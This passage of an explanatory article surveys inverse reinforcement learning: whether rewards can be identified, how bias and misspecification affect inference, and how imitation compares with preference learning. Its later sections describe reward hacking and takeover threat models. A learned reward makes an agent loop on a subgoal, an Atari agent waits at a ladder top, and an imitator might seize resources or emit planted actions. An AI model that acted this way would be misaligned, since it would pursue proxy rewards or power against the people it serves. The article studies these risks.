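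These are worst cases, and few observers would take rewards of plus and minus 1,000 seriously as an explanation for mild behaviour at a fork. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) limits the size of the rewards and proves that a reward function learned in one environment does transfer approximately to similar ones. The possible loss shrinks as the two environments' dynamics become more alike. With rewards capped at 1 in the last example, the shift from 50% to 51% can make the right turn look better by only 0.02, which isn't enough to change the forecast.

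So an observer who has seen an agent in only one environment can still make useful predictions about what it will do in a slightly different one, but needs an assumption about the agent that doesn't come from its behaviour. This assumption can be a limit on the size of rewards, a short list of features or a Bayesian prior.

### Watching the agent in two environments

An observer can also narrow the candidates by watching the agent somewhere else. At the rebuilt fork, the true reward implies that the agent goes left 73% of the time, the shaped reward implies 31%, and a liking for L implies 50%. A few dozen recordings there would probably rule out the shaped reward, while no number of recordings at the original fork could.

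Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent acts on the same reward function in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors. In each environment, the observer can choose any value for each state, which gives 50 unknowns in the grid. But the two sets of values must produce the same reward for every state and action, which gives 125 equations. If the environments differ enough, the observer can recover the reward function except for a constant added to every reward, which never affects the agent's choices.

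The proof also provides a way to test whether a preference lasts. An observer can always find a reward function that fits an agent's policy in one environment. Fitting its policies in two environments means solving 125 equations with 50 unknowns, which usually have no solution, so finding a reward function that fits both is evidence that the same preference is behind them. If no reward function fits both, the agent's preferences may have changed, or the observer may be wrong about its beliefs, its discounting or how it makes choices.

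The condition for "different enough" in this proof is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that takes only a standard matrix calculation. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

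Here $n$ is the number of states, $k$ is the number of actions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^i_a$ is the table of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The *rank* is the number of independent columns. The constant makes a rank of $2n$ impossible, so a rank of $2n-1$ means that only the constant is ambiguous.

Fairly modest differences can satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues tested it in a grid of 100 cells where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. They could recover the reward function by watching the agent with this probability at 20% and again at 40%, or with two different discount factors under the same dynamics. They also point out that observing a single agent is enough if its surroundings change over time and its reward function doesn't.

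However, these results assume that the observer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests experts who share a reward function but have unknown discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every guess at the discount factors had a matching reward function that reproduced both policies perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. In the full tests across all problems, only the true discount factors gave a reward function that fit.

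### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can't infer some parts of a reward function, however many environments it sees. Suppose it sometimes rains on the grid. The agent may love rain or hate it, but it can't affect the weather, so rain adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the agent's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any variable that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward function. Such variables, including customer demand and stock market movements, are common in economics.

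This gap matters to a helper deciding whether to offer the agent a trip to a drier town, and to a forecaster predicting whether the agent would accept. It doesn't harm a forecaster's predictions as long as the agent can't choose what weather it gets.

An observer can therefore predict correctly without knowing the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues showed that recordings from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third when watching the agent there would not narrow down the reward function any further. All the reward functions that fit the recordings then predict the same behaviour in the third environment.

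They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra cell in a direction it can't influence. The reward function remained ambiguous, as they had proved it must. But after they had observed experts under four different wind patterns, observing more experts added nothing, and the recovered reward function gave the right policy under a new pattern.

Rolland and colleagues also tested a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix for two levels of variability, 0.02 and 0.04, had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward function. Yet those two levels were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at 0.6. When they also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

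Economists call a forecast an *identified counterfactual* if every reward function that fits the data implies it. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives conditions for telling which forecasts have this property. In the original fork, suppose someone adds 0.5 to the agent's reward for turning right. The total for going right rises from 0 to 0.5 under both the true reward and the shaped one. Both therefore imply that the agent will go right 38% of the time, so the observer can make this forecast without knowing which reward is correct.

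Now suppose a new rule doubles the agent's reward for the right turn itself. The true reward is 0, so doubling it changes nothing. The shaped reward rises from 1.8 to 3.6, and the total for going right rises from 0 to 1.8. An observer using the shaped reward will wrongly predict that the agent mostly goes right. The observer can therefore predict the effect of adding a known amount to the reward when the dynamics stay the same, but generally not the effect of multiplying an unknown reward. This fits Marschak's maxim of estimating only what the decision requires, because an economist forecasting the effect of a fixed subsidy may not need to know which reward function is true.

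### How different the environments must be

The rank condition can hold for two environments that are almost useless for learning what the agent wants. The condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly, but a real observer can only estimate each policy from a limited number of recordings.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, which could stand for a machine being on or off. The agent has two buttons and earns 1 whenever the machine is on. In the first environment, the machine has a 75% chance of being off at the next step, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the chance is 25%, except that one button makes a machine that is already off very slightly more likely to stay off.

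The agent's choices hardly matter in either environment, so it presses the buttons almost at random. An agent with the opposite preference would do nearly the same. The rank condition holds as long as the one button has any effect, but an observer with limited data could easily infer that the agent wants the machine off. In a third environment, where one button reliably turns the machine off, a helper pursuing this reversed reward would turn it off at every opportunity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate a loss of about 4.8, when the most any policy could collect is 10.

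They explain the problem geometrically. For each environment, the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions. With two environments, the true reward function lies on both surfaces, so the observer looks for where they cross. A small error in the position of either surface moves the crossing only slightly if the surfaces meet at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel.

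Suppose the observer finds a reward function under which the agent's behaviour in both environments is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If an imitator then uses this reward function in any other environment, its loss by the agent's own standards is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the surfaces, ignoring the direction that only adds a constant to every reward, and $C$ depends on the problem. The bound is about 90 times larger at 6 degrees than at 60 degrees.

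The guarantee is weak in practice because $C$ can be extremely small. For softmax agents with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and $\sigma$ equal to 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for the bound includes a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. They acknowledge that the constants are large and say it may be possible to improve them.

Their experiments suggest the angle is still a useful guide. They recorded simulated agents in two windy grids, one with wind from the north and one with wind from the east, and inferred a reward function from the agents' behaviour. They then used it in a grid with wind from the south and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. In both test grids, transfer improved as the wind in the training grids got stronger, which made the training grids less alike.

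### Choosing where to watch

Collecting demonstrations often takes a lot of effort, while changing the environment may take little. A robotics laboratory can easily vary the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but needs a skilled person to give each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the observer choose which environment to see next.

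Their method first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then calculates how much the agent's policy in each environment would change if the uncertain parts of the estimate were different. The method collects the next demonstration in an environment where the policy would change a lot, because demonstrations there are informative. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment could resolve the uncertainty.

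Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial round, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In other environments, a further loss may remain regardless of the amount of data, because the agent's behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward function that no available environment reveals. The proofs assume a softmax agent with known noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

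In one test, a simulated agent moved through 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. After 20 demonstrations, a version of the method without the initial round did as well as an observer who took the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the ordinary cells equally. A person in an impossible maze might give up or get annoyed, so this strategy depends heavily on the softmax assumption.

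Villin and colleagues also compared methods on randomly generated environments. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, either from ten training environments or from just one of them, and then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

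| | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, observer chooses the environment (no initial round) | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust imitation (RIME), several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, simply copying the agent's behaviour worked better in new environments than planning with a reward function inferred through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Conditions in this test were close to ideal for IRL, because the agents had a fixed reward function and the observer had the right model of how they chose. IRL did better only when the observer had seen several environments. Even then, when the environments varied unevenly and the observer took them in turn, IRL was barely better than copying behaviour from one environment.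 This supports the case for inferring preferences, but only for observers who can watch the agent in varied environments.

### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

All these results assume that both the agent and the observer know how the environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops part of this assumption by supposing that the observer can see what the agent is trying to achieve, but not the agent's internal model of cause and effect.

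Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned from experience how often patients recover under each treatment. It also knows how recovery varies with blood pressure, which is either high or low. In the training data, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of them recover with B, but only half with A. Among all patients, 60% recover with B and 40% with A, so the AI chooses B.

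Now suppose that every new patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The AI may not keep choosing B, even though B worked better for patients with high blood pressure. Those patients may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness, and the AI has no data on what happens when a drug raises the blood pressure of someone who would otherwise have had low blood pressure.

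Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match everything the AI has seen. In the first, 80% of patients on the new drug would recover with B and 20% with A, while in the second, 40% would recover with B and 80% with A. The AI would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second, but its past behaviour would be the same either way.

The observer can still set limits on what the AI expects. For the 40% of patients who would have had high blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the AI's experience applies. For the other 60%, the AI could expect any recovery rate. Overall, it must expect between 40% and 100% of patients to recover with B, and between 20% and 80% with A. The rate it expects with B could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points below the rate with A to 80 points above it, so the observer can't rule out either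 choice.

Their first theorem makes this reasoning general. Suppose an outside change fixes some variable at the value $z$, and the agent has no other information about the case. Let $Y$ be the outcome that the agent cares about, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can be sure that the agent won't choose option $d^*$ if, for some other option $d$,

$$E_d[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)\;>\;E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

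Here $P_d(z)$ is how often the variable had the value $z$ in the recordings where the agent chose $d$, and $E_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average outcome in those cases. The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d^*$. If no pair of options meets the condition, at least one internal model that fits the recordings would lead the agent to choose $d^*$. A longer version of the formula covers agents that have other information about each case.

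With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment A if more than two thirds of the original patients had high blood pressure. The observer can predict the AI's behaviour in the new environment only if the recordings contain enough cases that resemble that environment. Recordings from several environments can narrow the range further, as they do for rewards.

The observer also has to know what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Partial information may not be enough either. In a variation of the example, the AI moves to a hospital for older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, and the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

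The theorem applies to any method that relies on behaviour and these assumptions alone. A behaviour model of the medical AI would probably predict treatment B for patients on the new drug, but that prediction would be no better justified than a preference model's. To do better, the observer needs outside knowledge about the agent's internal model, for example that this model includes no hidden common cause of certain variables.

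The assumptions also make the observer's inference easier, because they require the AI to have accurate beliefs about its training environment and to choose the option it expects to be best. If those beliefs can be off by up to 10 percentage points, the difference between B and A can lie anywhere between −0.55 and 0.88, rather than between −0.4 and 0.8.

Finally, the AI may care about something slightly different from the recovery that the observer measures. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the observer's measure also recover by the AI's, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value.

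## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes, and what follows if not?

The medical AI always chose the treatment it expected to work best, and the tea drinker chose by softmax. An observer needs a rule like these to infer what an agent wants from what it does. But people's real rule is complicated, because they procrastinate, misjudge risks and buy things they had meant to avoid. When someone buys a doughnut every afternoon, the observer sees only the combined result of a preference and a way of choosing, and has to decide how much to attribute to each.

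That decision matters most to a helper, because someone who loves doughnuts and someone who is trying to give them up need different help.

### Three explanations for one walk to the tea shop

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for the agent's way of choosing, including all its biases. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy:

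$$\pi=p(R)$$

They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly, so more recordings would add nothing. The observer only has to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$. For the tea drinker, at least three splits work equally well:

| Reward function | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 10, coffee 8 | Picks the highest total | Fetch tea |
| Tea −10, coffee −8 | Picks the lowest total | Keep both drinks away |
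| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards | Nothing, since the agent has no preferences |

Watching the agent in a second environment can rule out a shaped reward, but it can't distinguish an agent that maximises R from one that minimises −R. Both turn round and go for coffee when the barrier goes up, and they act identically in every other possible layout. The agent with no preferences also acts the same way if its fixed rule covers every layout.

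Every reward function fits the recorded policy, because the observer can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and returns that policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function. As a result, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using an earlier theorem.

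### Why simplicity doesn't help

The explanation that an agent is trying to fail at everything, but not succeeding, seems contrived. Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

By this measure, the agent that minimises −R is almost exactly as simple as the agent that maximises R, because their programs differ only by two minus signs.

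The explanation that the agent has no preferences does even better, because it is always among the shortest available. Any program that describes the correct pair can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a short extra command turns that policy into a planner that ignores its rewards. For the tea drinker, the program might still contain the numbers 10 and 8 and a search for the best route, but under this explanation all of this is habit.

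The correct pair is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each of the agent's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of those people would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. That can't be determined from their behaviour alone, and people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

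Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. But the argument about −R doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that a helper can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants tea or wants to avoid it.

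### What an observer can add

The observer can rule out the second explanation by assuming that agents usually get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, a judgement about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

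The assumption can be fairly weak. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer only states a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, then looks for all the reward functions that fit those limits. Suppose the observer assumes that the tea drinker's choices leave it at most 1 worse off than its best option would. This rules out rewards of −10 and −8, under which walking to the tea shop would leave the agent 6.6 worse off than buying nothing. However, the agent's behaviour can't show whether the chosen limit is right.

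The observer could also ask the agent what it wants, which can reveal a lot that its actions don't, such as a smoker's wish to quit. But speech is also behaviour, so the observer still needs a rule for deciding which statements to believe and inferring preferences from them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

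### Giving in to the doughnuts

A more detailed approach is to list some likely biases and infer them along with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this to the example of Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way.

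Her route isn't the best way to get either meal. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted doughnuts, another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. An observer who assumes softmax choice has to treat part of her walk as random error.

Evans and colleagues explain it by *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of temptation, in which a reward $d$ steps away is multiplied by

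$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. Suppose $k$ is 1, the café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café eight.

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting, at the start | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/9 = 1.1 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, at the shop door | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Ordinary discounting (0.9), at the start | 3.5 | 4.3 |
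| Ordinary discounting (0.9), at the shop door | 6.0 | 7.3 |

With ordinary discounting, Alice would prefer the café throughout the walk. With hyperbolic discounting, she sets off for the café but changes her mind when she reaches the shop. Evans and colleagues call her a *naive* agent because she doesn't foresee this. A *sophisticated* agent with the same preferences would expect to give in, and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

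Their program applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and types of discounting. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A program that allowed only ordinary choice concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise.

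Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error is seven percentage points, so this doesn't show that most people would agree. It is also only a comparison with other people's guesses, since nobody knows what an imaginary agent really wants.

Other explanations also fit Alice's choice. People who knew nothing about her history were more likely to suggest that she didn't know about the closer branch, or preferred the further one, than that she had given in to temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

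An observer who knows that Alice's choice changed at the door still has to decide which choice to respect. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values, 10 and 6, as her real preferences, which makes the doughnut a mistake. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging by the earlier preference if the change comes from temptation, but by the later one if it comes from new circumstances such as illness or parenthood. This seems sensible, but an observer who sees only a plan and then a different choice can't always tell which of these caused the change.

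### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can write it again.

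They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in random grids of 196 cells, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. Each of these also had a noisy version. The observer's planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned a policy.

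Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues gave the network one of two kinds of help. In the first method, it learned from 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, it had no known rewards but began as a copy of a perfect planner, and the program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agents' behaviour.

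Each method's score is the share of the maximum reward that a helper would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward function. The first method averaged 90% across all 12 kinds of agent and the second 86%. The same kind of network averaged 80% when it assumed softmax choice and 67% when it assumed perfect choice. Learning the biases therefore worked better than making either standard assumption.

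They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' actions after the walls moved. The results for the agent that planned perfectly are especially interesting:

| Observer's planner | Reward a helper would earn | Actions predicted in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes softmax choice | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
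| Network, starts as a perfect planner and then learns | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learns with neither kind of help | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network with no help predicted behaviour best, even in new layouts, but its reward function was almost useless to a helper. The exact planner predicted behaviour worst but had the best reward function. Agents often had several equally good moves, so high accuracy was difficult, but the comparison shows that a method can predict well in a new context without having learned what the agent wants.

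The exact planner's results also show how much the network's own errors lowered scores. The planner scored at least 96% for four of the five biased agents without noise, although it ignored their biases, but only 9% for an unbiased but noisy agent. In these grids, assuming too little noise was far more harmful than ignoring most of the biases.

Shah and colleagues conclude that observers need a compromise between learning an agent's biases and assuming them, at least until planning networks improve. Their test was also easier than the real problem, because each simulated agent had the same bias in every grid, whereas a person may be overconfident about deadlines and too cautious about money.

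### How wrong can the choice rule be?

Observers usually assume softmax choice and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed choice rule do no harm. Assuming perfect choice is the least robust option, because no departure from it is guaranteed to be harmless. An observer who assumes softmax still infers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, as long as the agent takes its best action more often than any other and every action at least occasionally. Getting the noise level $\sigma$ wrong only makes every preference look too strong or too weak.

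Getting the discount factor or the dynamics wrong causes the same trouble as changing them, even if the error is tiny. Suppose the true discount factor at the original fork in the road is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer could explain the agent's behaviour by a reward of 910 for turning right and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving R one step later, which cancel out because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. With the true discount factor, their total value is 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, so a helper using these rewards would turn right.

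Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large such errors can be, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can lead to a difference of 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards, which means they are almost unrelated. This is worrying because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

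They also proved that a tiny change in the agent's policy can lead to an error close to 1. For example, when $\sigma$ is 1, an agent that prefers tea by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one that prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse these agents and get the preference backwards. The mistake hardly matters, because neither agent loses much by getting the wrong drink, but the scale ignores the strength of preferences and counts the mistake as a complete reversal.

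Like the earlier results on transfer, these are worst cases. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and they support this with tests on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, is usually false, and that another is hard to interpret. They accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions may avoid some of their own negative results, provided the set still includes the true one.

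Mistakes can even help an observer who understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one the person prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward.

### Christiano's easy problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and unlimited data, in the form of a table of everything a person would do or say after any sequence of experiences. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and he says it remains wide open.

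The usual way to improve a machine-learning model is to make its predictions more accurate, but the table for Alice already predicts perfectly that she will buy the doughnut. A system that follows the table will buy the doughnut too. To do better than Alice, the system must separate the parts of her behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. A model of her errors makes this separation, so Christiano writes that it "isn't an afterthought". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and predictive accuracy can't show whether it is right.

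Christiano agrees that simple error models work in narrow domains. A driver going from one place to another behaves fairly rationally, and softmax may describe the driver's remaining mistakes well enough. He doesn't expect such models to work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

He therefore distinguishes two aims in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In *ambitious value learning*, a system learns what a person wants in the very long term. It could keep pursuing the person's goals after their death, and might choose completely different intermediate steps than they would. In *narrow value learning*, the system learns the person's present subgoals, such as arranging an appointment, and helps with those. The simplest version of narrow value learning is to imitate the person.

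A narrow learner doesn't need to know why Alice wants the appointment, or whether she would still want it after a year's reflection, so it will also help her with badly chosen subgoals. But *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow approach. People with capable assistants could make and carry out sophisticated plans of their own, so help with short-term goals may be all they need.

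### When a means becomes an end

How safe it is to learn subgoals depends on how the system uses them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a system can do very badly if it gives even a little reward to something people want only as a step towards something else.

Their example has three states, which could stand for waiting for a tea shop to open, queueing and drinking tea. Waiting is worth 0, queueing −1 and tea 100. The shop has a 1% chance of opening at each step. An agent in the queue can either let everyone else go first and stay in the queue, or move forward and get its tea, after which the shop closes and the wait begins again.

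The best policy is to queue and drink the tea whenever possible. One cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives 5 for queueing. Staying in the queue forever then appears to earn 5 per step, while drinking the tea whenever possible appears to earn only about 1. A planner with this reward function stays in the queue and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

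Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V$ of each state:

$$\hat r=(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha V$$

They prove that for any fixed $\alpha$ above zero, the planner gets stuck in the middle state if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The danger arises when the agent can reach a valuable goal only rarely but can repeat a step towards it at will.

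A common method of learning rewards can cause this confusion. People choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the method treats their choice as a comparison of the total reward within each clip. But someone comparing a clip that ends in the queue with one that ends in the street will probably choose the queue, because tea comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip lasts one step and the comparisons link all the states, the method returns $V$ as its estimate of $r$. With longer clips, it returns a mixture of the two.

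Some evidence comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder to get a key. The reward function it had learned from people also gave it credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could make a similar mistake with patients who have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, but a system that gets credit for this step might repeat it forever, since a cured patient would give it no more chances to earn credit. The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof covers only the three-state example.

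### Is imitation safer?

A planner looks for whatever scores highest, so if the reward function overrates a reachable state, the planner may go straight there. An imitator has no such score to maximise. If it copies customers at the tea shop, it will queue and then buy tea as they do. It will also repeat human mistakes, such as buying Alice's doughnut, and its own errors may lead it away from the recorded behaviour. But when it works well, it does roughly what a person would have done.

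Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, they conclude that it would probably not cause extinction.

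They reply to six objections, mostly about some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the idea that very accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices needs the goal of accuracy, and might find that it could predict better by first taking control of the world's resources.

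Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting the next action is a short-term goal, which gives little reason to seek power. They add that this part of the system would have no experience of affecting anything outside its own computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect only that computation, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

Christiano suggested that a predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere have been generating its data and will at some point insert a false action to serve their own ends. If the predictor took this hypothesis seriously, it might output the false action. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world from many others to reproduce the data. A theory that singles out our world without the beings is simpler, so the predictor should prefer it. Christiano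 thinks only that his argument might apply to the systems people will build.

Cohen and Hutter's case is probably weakest where it assumes that the imitator will still imitate well in situations unlike its training data. An AI system might run as a million copies at once, for example, and no recording shows what a person would do in that position. Their conclusion also covers only extinction, and only systems trained purely to imitate. If a developer then trains the imitator to maximise a learned reward, the system can again end up pursuing that reward's errors.

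## When is storing behaviour cheaper than inferring a preference?

Ng and Russell called the reward function succinct, and an observer can check this by comparing the total size of a preference model with that of a behaviour model. The preference model's total has to include the planner, the maps and the corrections for wrong predictions as well as the rewards. Whether it is smaller depends largely on how many contexts the observer has to cover.

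### Measuring a description in bits

*Minimum description length* is a principle for choosing between explanations by how much they compress the data. In the simplest version, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. The second term is the log loss again, now in bits, because an outcome with probability $p$ under the hypothesis takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to describe. A vague hypothesis makes the first term small and the second large, and a very detailed one does the opposite.

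Suppose the observer has to record which shop the tea drinker visits on each trip. With no hypothesis, each trip takes 1 bit to record. If the observer knows that she chooses tea 67% of the time, a trip for tea takes 0.58 bits and a trip for coffee 1.60, an average of about 0.915. Writing down "67%" takes about 6.6 bits, so the hypothesis saves space only after about 80 trips.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the bits as a message from a sender to a receiver, and the message can leave out anything both already have. The number of bits a planner adds therefore depends heavily on whether both already have one. A delivery robot that plans its own routes can use the same planner to predict someone else's, with no extra bits. A program that only counts turns at junctions would need extra bits to describe a planner.

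The same idea gives a fair measure of the description length of a neural network, which can have millions of weights and still have learned something simple. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the correct answers in batches, and after each batch both train on all the answers so far, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. The model's description length is the number of extra bits this takes compared with using the fully trained network from the start. On two standard image collections, Yang and colleagues found that this length had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with how much worse a network did on new images than on its training images. A short description is therefore useful even when storage is plentiful, because it suggests that the model will also be right about new cases of the same kind.

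### The break-even point

Suppose the observer has to cover $K$ contexts. A preference model needs a reward function ($R$ bits) and a planner ($P$ bits) once, then a map ($m$ bits) and corrections for wrong predictions ($c$ bits) for each context. A behaviour model needs only a policy ($b$ bits) for each context:

$$C_{\text{preference}}=R+P+K(m+c),\qquad C_{\text{behaviour}}=Kb$$

The two costs are equal when

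$$K=\frac{R+P}{b-m-c}$$

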